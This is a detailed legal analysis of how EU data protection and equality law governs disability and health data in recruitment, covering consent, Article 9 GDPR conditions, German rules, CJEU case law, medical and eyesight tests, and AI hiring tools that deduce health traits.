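Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, informed, specific to a purpose, and as easy to withdraw as to give. In recruitment, the difficulty is whether the candidate gives it freely. In its guidelines on consent (2018, lightly updated in 2020), the EDPB calls it problematic for employers to rely on consent from current or future employees, because a person who depends on an employer is unlikely to be able to refuse without fear of the consequences.

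An applicant has no salary from the insurer to lose, but the insurer can reject her more easily than it can dismiss an employee. EU regulators treat the two groups alike. Their 2017 guidance on data processing at work covers applicants too, according to the National Law Review's *EU Article 29 Working Party Releases Extensive GDPR Guidance*. The employer must also prove that the consent was valid. Even a perceived imbalance of power makes this difficult, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP notes in *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment*.

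Relying on the wrong legal basis can lead to a large fine. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for using consent as the basis for processing its employees' data when consent was not appropriate, as the law firm Blake Morgan reports in *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent*. PwC was actually relying on other grounds, which it had not disclosed to its staff. An insurer would make a similar mistake if it required candidates to tick "I consent" before booking an interpreter it must provide anyway.

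Ruohonen (2024) goes further in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* and treats consent as invalid because of the recruitment setting itself. He discusses developers who collect sensitive data to correct bias. His position is too strict as a general rule, because the EDPB accepts consent from employees in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In the EDPB's example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to be filmed gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming.

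The deaf candidate's request fails that test. If she refuses to let the insurer use the information, it cannot book the interpreter, and she has to sit through an interview she cannot follow.

Consent can, however, be valid if the insurer, after booking the interpreter, asks whether it may save her preference in her applicant profile in case she applies for another post. She can refuse without disadvantage, because her current application continues as before, nobody involved in the selection sees her answer, and she only has to type one line again next time. The question should have its own unticked box and expressly mention the disability information.

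German law makes it somewhat easier to rely on consent. Under section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act and the equivalent rule in the state of Hesse, an employee's consent may be free if it brings them a legal or economic advantage, or if the two sides have the same interests. The insurer could argue that the candidate's consent is free because both want an interview that works, but it has no reason to depend on consent when it can rely on its duty to adjust the interview.

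Consent is more useful for the candidate with the broken wrist, who probably has no right to a later typing test. Without a duty to adjust, the employer cannot rely on the employment-law condition to store her request, and explicit consent is the realistic alternative. An employer often has to read a request to find out whether it has a duty, so the employment-law condition plausibly covers that reading even if no duty exists.

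### Which Article 9 condition fits

| Condition in Article 9(2) | Does it cover the adjustment? |
|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | Only where the candidate can refuse at no cost |
| (b) Obligations and rights in employment law | Yes, with authorisation in EU or national law or a collective agreement |
| (e) Data the person has manifestly made public | No, she told one employer |
| (f) Legal claims | Not the booking, but possibly a later dispute about it |
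| (g) Substantial public interest | Only if a specific law provides for it |

If the candidate described herself as deaf on a public LinkedIn page, condition (e) would lift the ban for that fact, but not for her private request for an interpreter and extra time. The principles in Article 5 would still apply to the public fact, so the insurer could not use it to predict her performance.

If the interpreter doesn't turn up and the candidate sues, condition (f) lets the insurer use the booking record in its defence, but not collect health details from every applicant in case one of them sues.

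Condition (g) requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and contains specific safeguards. An employer cannot create that basis by declaring that inclusive hiring is in the public interest. Article 4a of the AI Act provides a ground for bias testing, and condition (h) covers medical assessments of a person's capacity to work, so neither covers using disability data to book an interpreter.

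The remaining condition, (b), requires the processing to be necessary to carry out obligations or exercise specific rights in the field of employment and social security law. EU law, national law or a collective agreement under national law must also authorise the processing and provide appropriate safeguards. An employer in a member state without such a rule cannot rely on an internal policy instead, however careful.

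In Germany, section 26(3) of the Federal Data Protection Act authorises employers to process special-category data if this is necessary to exercise rights or comply with obligations under labour or social security law, and if there is no reason to believe that the person has an overriding interest in preventing it (English text on DSGVO-Portal). The safeguards in section 22(2), such as restricted access and encryption, also apply. Under section 26(8), applicants count as employees (activeMind.legal).

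The interpreter booking easily meets these conditions. The insurer needs the information to comply with its duty, and the candidate has no interest in stopping a booking she asked for. Requesting her hearing-test results would not meet the conditions, because the insurer can book an interpreter without them. Passing her message to the ranking tool would also not meet them, because no employment-law duty requires it.

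### The limits on national rules and works agreements

In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (Case C-34/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified how much freedom Article 88 of the GDPR gives member states to make their own rules on employment data. During the pandemic the education ministry in Hesse let pupils follow lessons by live video. It asked the pupils or their parents for consent but not the teachers, and the teachers' staff committee sued. The ministry relied on a Hessian rule that allowed employers to process employees' data where necessary for the employment relationship.

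The CJEU held that a national rule under Article 88 must have content distinct from the GDPR's general rules and include suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. The Hessian rule appeared merely to repeat the necessity test in Article 6(1)(b). If a rule fails these requirements, national courts must disregard it and apply the GDPR directly, unless the rule qualifies as a legal basis under Article 6(3).

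The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Germany* that the Hessian rule is practically identical to section 26(1) of the federal act. An employer that cites section 26(1) as its ground for reading CVs would therefore do better to cite Article 6 of the GDPR instead.

The Court did not rule on section 26(3), the provision that matters to the deaf candidate. This provision is much more likely to survive than section 26(1). Article 9(2)(b) expressly leaves the authorisation to national law, which gives section 26(3) a purpose that section 26(1) lacks. Section 26(3) also adds a balancing test and refers to specific safeguards. Critics could still argue that its main sentence is close to a copy of Article 9(2)(b). A cautious employer will put the safeguards into practice and not just cite the section number.

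Employers and works councils cannot avoid these requirements by agreement. In *MK v K GmbH* (CJEU, Case C-65/23, 2024), a German company had moved employees' data from its SAP software to a server in the United States to test a new personnel system, Workday. A works agreement allowed it to transfer names, start dates, work telephone numbers and a few similar details. The chairman of the works council sought compensation, claiming that the company had also transferred his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status.

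The German court asked whether such an agreement had to comply only with Article 88, or also with Articles 5, 6 and 9. The CJEU held that it had to comply with all of them. The Court accepted that employers and works councils often know best what a workplace needs, but said they may not compromise on necessity for economic or practical reasons. National courts must be able to review necessity in full.

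The insurer and its works council can agree on which fields the scheduling tool contains and who may read them. They can also ban the use of adjustment requests in selecting candidates. They cannot agree to show all interviewers a candidate's diagnosis just because one shared screen is simpler.

### Does the employment-law condition work before hiring?

On one view, condition (b) rarely applies before hiring, because an employer has few labour-law obligations towards a person it does not yet employ. This is correct for much of the information recruiters might want. No duty requires the insurer to ask each applicant about past illnesses or estimate how much sick leave they will take.

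An employer can rely on Article 9(2)(b) before hiring, for example when a deaf candidate asks for an interpreter at her interview. The duty to make adjustments expressly covers access to employment, and it would be of little use to her if it began only after she had got through the interview without one. Article 9(2)(b) also covers the rights of the person concerned, and she is exercising such a right when she asks for an adjustment. The employer can use the condition only for the particular duty or right that makes the data necessary.

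Disability quotas also create such duties. Under Book IX of Germany's Social Code, employers with at least 20 posts must fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy for the shortfall. People normally count towards the quota if a public authority has assessed their degree of disability at 50 or more out of 100.

The quota alone gives the insurer little reason to ask applicants about disability, since the insurer can count severely disabled employees after hiring them. But other duties in the same law start earlier. An employer must inform the representative of its severely disabled staff as soon as a severely disabled person applies, though the applicant can refuse the representative's involvement. A public employer must also invite severely disabled applicants to an interview unless they are plainly unsuitable for the job. If an applicant chooses to disclose her status, both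 duties can bring it within condition (b) before any contract exists.

Neither duty requires the employer to know the cause of the disability. If the City of Cologne uses a ranking tool, it can record official disability status in a separate yes-or-no field, which the model doesn't need, and let its staff invite applicants who have that status whatever their rank.

Having official disability status is also separate from needing an adjustment. A deaf candidate who needs one may never have applied for the status, while a candidate who has the status because of a heart condition may need no adjustment. An employer that records both under "disability" will hold more data than it needs for either purpose.

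### Keeping the request out of the ranking tool

The insurer also uses a ranking tool, which the vendor sells in the same package as the scheduler. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR determines where the candidate's request may go.

Her message goes from the web form to the scheduling tool, which stores her need for a German Sign Language interpreter and 30 extra minutes. The tool sends the interpreting agency the date, place, language and subject of the interview so that the interpreter can prepare. The interviewers receive a 90-minute calendar entry and a note that an interpreter will attend, but not her original message. The ranking tool receives no data from the request.

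An employer may sometimes use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider, including the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, and the consequences for the person. Using disability data to rank candidates fails on all three. The candidate disclosed her deafness in order to take part on equal terms, and a lower score would put her at a disadvantage. Ruohonen describes a similar breach, in which a company collects sensitive data to correct bias in a recruitment system and then uses it for marketing.

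If the insurer hires her, using her request to plan adjustments at work would probably be compatible with the original purpose, because the two purposes are closely related. The insurer should still ask her what she needs at work, since her needs in a daily team meeting may differ from those in an interview.

Forbidding the ranking tool to use disability data may not be enough, because the candidate's request leaves traces elsewhere. The calendar entry lasts 90 minutes when everyone else's lasts 60. The status field may have read "awaiting interpreter" for two weeks, and a recruiter may have copied the message into a general notes field. If past interviewers tended to reject candidates with long slots, a model trained on calendar data could learn to score such candidates lower without processing any explicit mention of deafness.

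The safest design lets the ranking tool read only a short list of fields, such as qualifications and relevant experience. A list of forbidden fields is weaker because someone has to update it whenever the vendor adds a feature. The insurer can test the restriction with two invented applications that are identical except that one requests an interpreter. It should compare the data that reaches the ranking tool as well as the scores, because scores that match today may diverge after the next retraining.

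### The accessibility duty in the AI Act

Candidates have to disclose less if the software is accessible. Article 16(l) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the systems comply with accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives. Directive 2016/2102 covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. Directive 2019/882, the European Accessibility Act, covers listed products and services for consumers, such as smartphones, online shops and banking.

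This duty follows the same timetable as the other high-risk rules. The scheduling tool is not high-risk, so the duty does not apply to it, even though candidates use it to ask for adjustments. If a blind candidate's screen reader cannot read the tool's accessibility box, she has to rely on the duty to adjust. If the employer is a public body, she can usually also rely on the national rules that implement Directive 2016/2102.

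Article 16(l) of the AI Act can be read in two ways for high-risk tools. On a narrow reading, it applies only where one of the two directives already does. It would then add almost nothing for a private employer's video-interview tool, because recruitment software is not on the European Accessibility Act's list of products and services. On a broad reading, every high-risk system has to meet the standard set by the directives. Recital 80 supports the broad reading, since it calls on providers to ensure full compliance with accessibility requirements and to build the necessary measures into the design as far as possible.

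The broad reading would also help protect candidates' data. If a video-interview tool shows captions to everyone, a candidate who is hard of hearing can use them without disclosing their hearing loss. But captions do not replace an interpreter for a candidate whose first language is German Sign Language, so she will still have to ask for one.

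## Medical and eyesight tests before hiring

In a medical examination before hiring, the employer collects health information and may withdraw a job offer because of the result, whereas a candidate who asks for an interpreter decides what to reveal about her health. Two EU judgments about jobs at the EU's own institutions limit what health information an employer may seek and where it may get it.

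### The refused HIV test

In *X v Commission* (Case C-404/92 P, 1994), the Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's refusal to hire a man who had applied for six months of temporary work. De Smijter recounts in *Case C-404/92 P, X v. Commission* (1995) that the man declined the HIV test the medical service suggested at his examination on 15 March 1989. The service instead counted certain white blood cells, a test that can also indicate HIV, and found him unfit. The Court held that the right to private life includes the right to keep one's state of health secret, and that his refusal of the HIV test ruled out any other test likely to indicate the illness.

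According to Statewatch's *ECJ rules on health privacy in employment*, an institution need not recruit a candidate who has been properly informed and still refuses a test that the medical officer considers necessary for the job. The candidate's agreement limits what the doctors may do, but because refusing can mean losing the job, it is rarely freely given consent under the GDPR. The employer therefore needs a different legal ground for using the results.

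### A medical file from another employer

The second candidate, known as V, had worked for the Commission for about three years in total. In 2006 she had a medical examination for another post there, and the Commission's medical officer found her unfit. A committee of three doctors agreed in April 2007, after obtaining a psychiatric opinion. In late 2008 the European Parliament wanted to hire her for six months, from 2 February 2009, to cover for an official on maternity leave. The European Union Civil Service Tribunal set out these events in *V v Parliament* (2011) (Case F-46/09).

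| Date in December 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Parliament's medical service asks the Commission for V's medical file |
| 10 | Parliament offers V the post, subject to an examination on 7 January, and she accepts |
| 12 | A copy of the file arrives |
| 18 | Parliament's medical officer, who has not examined her, declares her unfit for any post in any EU institution |
| 19 | Parliament withdraws the offer |

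The Tribunal annulled the withdrawal because the staff rules required a medical examination and the medical officer had relied only on data more than a year and a half old. Under Parliament's internal rules, a medical result was normally valid for one year. Parliament argued that V's condition was chronic, but the Tribunal held that mental disorders change by nature and cannot justify excluding someone permanently. It had earlier upheld the Commission's refusal, but considered this irrelevant to whether V was fit in December 2008.

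Medical confidentiality also made Parliament's case harder to defend. Its lawyers had not seen the file, so they could not show that the medical officer had considered all the relevant facts. EU courts do not replace a doctor's assessment with their own, but they check that a refusal rests on a reasoned medical opinion with an understandable link between its findings and its conclusion.

Parliament also withdrew the offer after one day, although candidates had 20 days to appeal a negative opinion to a medical committee. It argued that it had to fill the post quickly. The Tribunal pointed out that maternity leave is not unusual and that there was probably still time to consult the committee before February.

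The Tribunal held that passing medical data to another institution interferes with private life, whatever the recipient does with it. Parliament had a legitimate interest in checking V's fitness, but it could have examined her on 7 January, or asked her for the information or for permission to obtain the file.

The transfer also breached Regulation 45/2001, the data protection law that then applied to EU institutions. The Commission had collected the data to decide whether V was fit for a post there. Using it to fill a post at Parliament was a new purpose, even though both institutions used the same fitness criteria, and no internal rule allowed the change. Parliament relied on the employment-law condition, the counterpart of Article 9(2)(b) of the GDPR. The Tribunal accepted that Parliament had a duty to check her fitness, but found that it did not need the old file to do so. A separate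 rule for health professionals allowed Parliament's doctors to assess V, but not to obtain another institution's file.

V received €25,000. She would have earned about €15,600 in the six months, but instead received about €960 a month in unemployment benefit. The Tribunal put her chance of being hired at 50%. Half the difference is roughly €4,900, and the Tribunal awarded €5,000 for this loss. The other €20,000 was for non-material damage. The breaches were particularly serious, Parliament had accused her of deliberately hiding the earlier examination, and its medical service now had information that would make an objective new assessment difficult.

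Regulation 45/2001 never applied to private employers, but the GDPR has much the same rules on purpose, accuracy and necessity. If two companies in a group share a recruitment platform that shows a "failed medical" label from one company's file to the other's recruiters, the second company would be using old health data for a new purpose, as Parliament did, perhaps without anyone having asked for it.

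### Who may handle the results

Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR lifts the ban on processing special-category data when the processing is necessary for purposes including occupational medicine, medical diagnosis and assessing "the working capacity of the employee". The processing must have a basis in EU or national law, or in a contract with a health professional. A candidate is not yet an employee, but the article does not limit occupational medicine or diagnosis to employees, so the condition can plausibly cover an examination before hiring.

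Under Article 9(3), only a professional bound by professional secrecy, someone working under that professional's responsibility, or another person with a legal duty of secrecy may handle the data. The duty of secrecy must come from EU or national law or from rules made by competent national bodies, such as a medical chamber, so a confidentiality clause in a recruiter's employment contract is not enough by itself. A doctor's assistant may enter measurements in the file under the doctor's responsibility, but a recruiter may not browse it.

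To tell the recruiter whether the company can hire the candidate, the doctor can answer "fit for the post", "not fit" or "fit with these adjustments" without disclosing the diagnosis. A restriction such as "no work at heights" is more useful to the recruiter than a diagnosis of epilepsy, whose effects the recruiter would mostly have to guess. Legalguide.ie's *Health Use* records that, before the GDPR, the Irish data protection authority similarly considered that an employer would not normally have a legitimate interest in the precise nature of an illness.

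A finding of fitness for work is itself health data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidelines concerning the processing of health data in the workplace* (2009), written for the EU institutions, count certificates of fitness for work as health data alongside laboratory tests. The employer therefore needs its own Article 9 condition to receive the finding, usually the one for employment law.

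Many employers send candidates to an outside occupational health provider. The UK ICO's guidance *What if we use occupational health schemes?* treats a provider with its own medical obligations as a controller rather than the employer's processor. The GDPR's definitions support this reading. The usual processor clause requiring the vendor to return all data to the customer is therefore unsuitable because it would send the medical files to the employer.

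### When the employer has its own medical service

The Tribunal in *V* did not object to the doctors and the employer belonging to the same institution. The Court of Justice considered such an arrangement under the GDPR in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023) (Case C-667/21), often called *ZQ* after the letters that replace the claimant's name. ZQ worked in the IT department of the Medizinischer Dienst Nordrhein, a German public body whose doctors check for the statutory health insurers whether people on sick leave are unable to work. ZQ had been ill since 22 November 2017 and was receiving €88.34 a day in sick pay, according to the judgment of the LAG Düsseldorf, the regional labour court. In June 2018 his insurer asked the Medizinischer Dienst to assess him.

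A doctor there telephoned ZQ's own doctor, who told ZQ about the call. ZQ asked a colleague in the IT department to photograph the report, and then sued for compensation. He argued that a different medical service should have assessed him, so that his colleagues could not access his health data.

The CJEU held that Article 9(2)(h) can cover a medical service that assesses one of its own employees, as long as it acts as a medical service and not as an employer. The GDPR does not require a neutral outside body to make the assessment. Article 9(3) also does not require the service to deny all of the employee's colleagues access to the data. Member states may impose such a rule under Article 9(4), and the general duty of security may require similar measures. A national rule must still leave Article 9(2)(h) usable in practice, as Taylor Wessing's *Analysis of the ECJ ruling C-667/21 of 21 December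 2023* (2023) points out.

The Court also confirmed that processing under Article 9(2)(h) needs a lawful basis under Article 6 as well. Its formal answer concerns only condition (h), but according to the law blog datenrecht.ch, the Court's reasoning covers all special-category data.

ZQ got no compensation. FGvW's *Labor law protection of employee data* reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected his final appeal in June 2024 and found that the employer did not have to ensure that no other employee could access the data. The CJEU had held that compensation under the GDPR only covers the damage, and that the degree of fault does not affect the amount. V's €20,000, which partly reflected how serious the breaches were, is therefore a poor guide to what a candidate could claim from a private employer.

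If someone objects that only an outsider may examine candidates, an employer with a company doctor can cite *ZQ* in response. The employer cannot rely on the judgment when a personnel manager opens the doctor's file to choose between two finalists, because the manager is acting for the employer.

### The pilot's eyesight test

One of the European Commission's draft examples for the AI Act is a system that uses cameras and sensors to measure pilot candidates' visual acuity and reaction speed. It checks whether they meet the thresholds for passenger flights, and the result directly determines whether they are eligible for long-haul or short-haul work. The measurements are health data even if a candidate sees perfectly, because recital 35 of the GDPR counts information from testing a part of the body as health data.

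Rejecting a candidate for poor eyesight may be disability discrimination. Article 4(1) of Directive 2000/78 lets member states allow a difference in treatment based on a characteristic related to disability if the characteristic is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", the aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. Good eyesight clearly qualifies in principle for pilots, so any dispute is likely to be about how good it must be.

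EU aviation rules require airline pilots to hold a Class 1 medical certificate, for which their eyesight must reach 0.7 in each eye and 1.0 with both eyes together on the decimal scale, with glasses or contact lenses if necessary. The rules set no separate eyesight threshold for long-haul flights, so an airline that demands more for those flights has to justify the difference itself. In *Prigge* (Case C-447/09, 2011), Lufthansa failed to justify an age limit in a collective agreement, which ended its pilots' contracts at 60. The Court of Justice accepted that flying requires particular physical capabilities, but found the limit disproportionate because national and international rules allowed pilots to fly until 65.

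The airline must also consider adjustments. In *Tartu Vangla* (Case C-795/19, 2021), an Estonian prison officer lost his job because his hearing fell below a fixed threshold. The rules let officers wear glasses for the eyesight test but not a hearing aid for the hearing test. The Court held that EU law prohibits such an absolute threshold if nobody checks whether the officer could do the job with adjustments. An AI system that measures only uncorrected vision would have the same defect.

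If a candidate fails a justified requirement for long-haul flights but meets the one for short-haul flights, the airline should consider him for a short-haul vacancy. The CJEU's *HR Rail* (2022) requires employers to consider moving a disabled worker to a vacant post that he can do, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. That case concerned a trainee whom the Belgian railways had already recruited, so it is uncertain how far the duty extends to applicants.

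An experienced pilot already has a Class 1 medical certificate, and a beginner can get one from an aeromedical centre. The certificate shows that the candidate's eyesight meets the legal standard, and the airline is legally required to use only pilots with a valid one. Measuring acuity again is hard to justify because checking the certificate is less intrusive, and Parliament lost in *V* because a less intrusive option was available. Reaction speed is different because the aviation rules set no figure for it. To measure it, the airline needs an Article 6 basis, such as its legitimate interest in safety, and evidence that its threshold is relevant to safe flying. It can also limit the test to candidates who have received a conditional offer, which might mean testing 12 people instead of 300.

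The doctor needs to keep the raw measurements, but the recruiter doesn't need to see them. A candidate who fails may dispute the result, and nobody can check it from a "fail" alone.

| Data | Doctor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity of each eye and reaction times | Yes | No |
| Camera recording | Only while needed to check the measurement | No |
| Fit or not fit for the post, with the date | Yes | Yes |
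| Condition such as "must wear corrective lenses" | Yes | Yes, if it affects the work |

If the system tests only eyesight, a "fail" on the recruiter's screen reveals that the candidate sees poorly. The doctor can avoid this by giving one finding for the whole medical assessment. The date of the finding also matters because findings become outdated, as V's did.

The camera may also record more than the airline is testing for, since eye movements can point to a neurological disorder. After *X v Commission*, a medical service should not use them to look for an illness if the candidate has refused a test for it. The safest setting computes the reaction time and deletes the recording once the doctor has checked the result.

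Vendors often supply such a system with a dashboard for recruiters. To meet Article 9(3), the airline should instead have the vendor send the measurements to the doctor's system, and the vendor's staff should work under the doctor's responsibility and a legal duty of secrecy. The doctor should also repeat any failed measurement with a conventional test before declaring a candidate unfit.

**High-risk status.** The Commission classes the system as high-risk because it evaluates candidates' suitability, and finds that no exemption applies, given the system's tasks and its influence on the outcome. Like the ranking tool, the system also profiles people, because the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes evaluating their health. A doctor's signature on each result therefore would not exempt it.

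### The same test for an office job

If an insurer used the same system to choose between applicants for an accounts job, the system would still be high-risk, because point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment for any kind of work. But most of the legal grounds for using it would no longer apply.

An accountant has to read figures on a screen, but can enlarge them or have a screen reader read them aloud. Acuity of 1.0 is therefore not a genuine and determining requirement, and rejecting someone with low vision for missing it would very likely be unlawful discrimination. Reaction speed in milliseconds is even less relevant to the job. Hiring a doctor to run the test would not help the insurer, because Article 9(2)(h) requires the processing to be necessary as well as confidential. The insurer can instead check whether applicants can do the work by giving them a sample spreadsheet and letting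 them use their usual software.

EU Directive 90/270 entitles workers to an eye test before they start regular screen work, and to special glasses at no cost to them if the work requires these and ordinary glasses won't do. The insurer can offer this test to the person it has hired. The optician then needs to tell the insurer only whether to pay for glasses.

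## Tools that deduce a disability from a CV, a voice or a face

Recruitment software can deduce a disability from information that candidates gave for other reasons, such as the dates on a CV or the pauses in a recorded answer. Candidates rarely find out, and the employer that bought the software may not know either. By contrast, when an airline tests candidates' eyesight, both the airline and the candidates know that it is collecting health data.

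### Guessed traits in the UK audits

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) is probably the most detailed official account of how vendors handle deduced traits. It covers the United Kingdom, whose data protection law still resembles the GDPR. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates, all of which took part voluntarily. The auditors read the companies' policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and checked design documents and system specifications. They made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part.

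Several vendors guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone, instead of asking, and added the guesses to candidates' profiles. Some did this to check their tools for bias, and others to help employers find candidates who would make the workforce more diverse. Some tools also let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics.

The ICO treats a deliberate guess about a candidate's ethnicity as special-category data, just as if she had stated it herself. Some vendors had not treated their guesses this way and had no Article 9 condition for them. Candidates often didn't know the guesses existed, so they could hardly ask for a copy or correct them. A guess about gender is still personal data, but it falls outside Article 9, which doesn't list gender.

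The vendors guessed only gender, ethnicity and age. Their data did not let them estimate disability or the other characteristics that UK equality law protects. The audits are therefore good evidence that vendors overlook Article 9 when they deduce a trait, but not that they deduce disabilities on purpose. The auditors left out biometric tools, such as emotion detection in video interviews, and generative AI, such as chatbots, but included tools that scored interview transcripts and tools that assessed a candidate's tone in video interviews to predict personality type.

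The ICO has since turned from vendors to employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of them probably let software make some hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many employers do not acknowledge this and so neglect safeguards such as bias monitoring, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). The law firm dates the ICO report to 31 March 2026 and reads it as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. The employers volunteered, so those with the worst practices may be missing. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) also notes that UK law has changed to make automated hiring decisions easier. This makes the findings a less direct guide to the EU.

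### Three rulings on deduced data

The EU Court of Justice has explained in three judgments when a deduction falls under Article 9, but none of them concerns hiring.

In *OT* (Case C-184/20, 2022), the head of a Lithuanian public body refused to file a declaration of private interests that would have named their spouse or partner. The national ethics commission would have published the declaration online. Article 9 doesn't list partners' names, but a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name through what the Court called "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The Court held that publishing such data amounts to processing special-category data.

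*Meta Platforms* (Case C-252/21, 2023) concerned Facebook's practice of recording its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking those visits to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if such data reveal special-category information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to discover it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, Article 9's ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Court left the German court to decide whether the visits revealed such information.

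In *Lindenapotheke* (Case C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacy sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued it for processing customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court of Justice held that a customer's order is health data even if it is only probable that she will take the medicine herself. An order for hay fever tablets, for example, is health data even though she may be buying them for her son. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, had considered the link between the order and the customer's health too uncertain.

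### A broad reading and a narrow one

On a broad reading of these rulings, information is health data whenever someone could deduce an illness or disability from it, even if there are many other explanations. On a narrow reading, it is health data only if it makes a health condition likely in its context, or if someone uses it to deduce one. The Court has not set a minimum probability, so both readings remain arguable.

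The EDPB's guidelines on video devices, finalised in January 2020, support the narrow reading. They treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as special-category data only if someone processes it to deduce such data. But the guidelines predate all three rulings and are hard to reconcile with *Meta Platforms*, where the company's aim was irrelevant. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 reform of the GDPR would have gone further and limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. The Commission dropped the idea before it published the proposal.

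The choice of reading matters for only two of the following four signals.

| Signal | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year gap in employment | Ordinary data until someone attributes it to illness | Health data |
| Membership of a patients' group | Usually health data | Health data |
| Request for a screen-reader version of a test | Health data | Health data |
| Slow typing in a timed game | Ordinary data until someone draws a conclusion about health | Health data |

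A two-year gap in a CV doesn't make any particular illness likely, because the candidate may have been raising a child, studying, looking for a job or recovering from an operation. By contrast, a person who orders hay fever tablets probably has hay fever or lives with someone who does. But if a recruiter types "two years out, burnout?" into the notes field, Article 9 covers that note, even though it is only a guess and may be wrong.

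A program can make the same deduction without naming an illness. The label "absence risk: high" is in effect a prediction about the candidate's health if the vendor trained the program on records of sick leave, and recital 35 of the GDPR counts disease risk as health data. If the training data was resignations instead, the label is probably ordinary personal data.

A CV that lists membership of a multiple sclerosis society closely resembles the pharmacy order. The candidate may have joined because she has the disease or because her father does, and the Court's wording in *Meta Platforms* also covers information about other people. If she instead worked for the society as an accountant, the entry reveals hardly anything about anyone's health.

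A candidate who asks for the screen-reader version is very likely to have a visual impairment or, less often, a reading difficulty such as dyslexia. Even if she only clicks a button to request it, the system records the click, so the employer holds health data. A click on a button for larger text is weaker evidence, because many people with ordinary eyesight use it.

Slow typing may be due to arthritis, an old laptop or a crying baby in the next room. But in *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Giancardo and colleagues used the timing of key presses to distinguish people with early Parkinson's from people without it. On the narrow reading of "health data", these timings are ordinary data in a game that only counts finished tasks, but become health data once a tool analyses them for motor problems.

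Under the broad reading, an employer would need an Article 9 condition to read almost any application, because nearly every CV has a gap, a photograph or a hobby that could hint at the applicant's health. Explicit consent is the only condition that could cover so many CVs, and regulators distrust consent from job applicants. The employer would also have to protect a graduation date as strictly as a diagnosis, which would make it harder to single out the data that need extra care.

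The narrow reading leaves candidates exposed in a different way, because a ranking model can mark down career gaps without anyone deducing an illness. The vendor can then truthfully deny that it processes health data, and a candidate whom the model rejects over a career gap caused by cancer treatment has to rely on employment law, with very little evidence.

An employer can reasonably treat the patients' group and the screen-reader request as health data from the start. It can treat the gap and the typing speed as ordinary data if nobody uses them to draw conclusions about health, though this is risky until the Court rules on a case involving a CV. The employer can reduce that risk by keeping the gap and the typing speed out of the ranking unless the job requires them, which would help candidates whichever way the Court rules.

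### Why video and voice tools mark some people down

A typical video-interview tool records the candidate's answers, transcribes them and scores the transcript. Some tools also measure how fast the candidate speaks, how long they pause, how their pitch varies or how their face moves. The scoring model is usually trained on data from earlier candidates, such as those recruiters rated highly, and gives higher scores to people who resemble them.

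Suppose a candidate who stammers has two minutes for each answer, and the recording stops when he is halfway through what he wanted to say. The transcript contains repeated syllables and several transcription errors, so the text model gives the answer a low score for coherence. If the tool also measures pauses, it may count his as hesitation and deduct points again for the same stammer.

A video tool that scores "engagement" from gaze and expression will tend to rate some disabled candidates lower, even though it never identifies a disability. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less mobile and the voice quieter, and facial palsy can prevent one side of the mouth from smiling. Some autistic candidates look away from the screen while they think. The training data probably contained few people like them, and the vendor chose features that indicate engagement only in other people.

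A US case shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI assessed a candidate. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She had an automated video interview on the HireVue platform and was not promoted. According to the complaint, the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue responded that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment.

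### What accuracy and fairness require

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A transcript is a record of fact, so a candidate can have its errors corrected under Article 16, and an employer should let her check it before the tool scores it. A score is harder to correct because it is partly an opinion. But an employer that records a communication score of 34 out of 100 as a fact about her needs evidence that the tool measures communication in people who speak like her.

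Average accuracy is not enough evidence. If 10 of 1,000 candidates stammer and the tool misjudges all 10 but judges everyone else correctly, it is still 99% accurate. One vendor in the UK audits had not planned any accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool only gave recruiters indicative grades, but it added that this standard would usually be too low for software that makes decisions on its own.

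The fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a) applies to how the employer treats candidates, even if its data are correct. The EDPB interprets it as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. A person who applies to pack parcels expects the interviewer to judge what she says. If the tool also scores her eyebrow movements, the employer has to tell her beforehand and will struggle to explain how they are relevant to the job.

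The job also determines which measurements the employer can justify. Clear speech is relevant to working on a telephone helpline but mostly irrelevant to answering text chats, so an employer hiring for text chat can switch off the voice analysis and let candidates type their answers. The employer still has to consider adjustments for telephone candidates, such as a longer time limit or a live interview with someone who can ask them to repeat a word.

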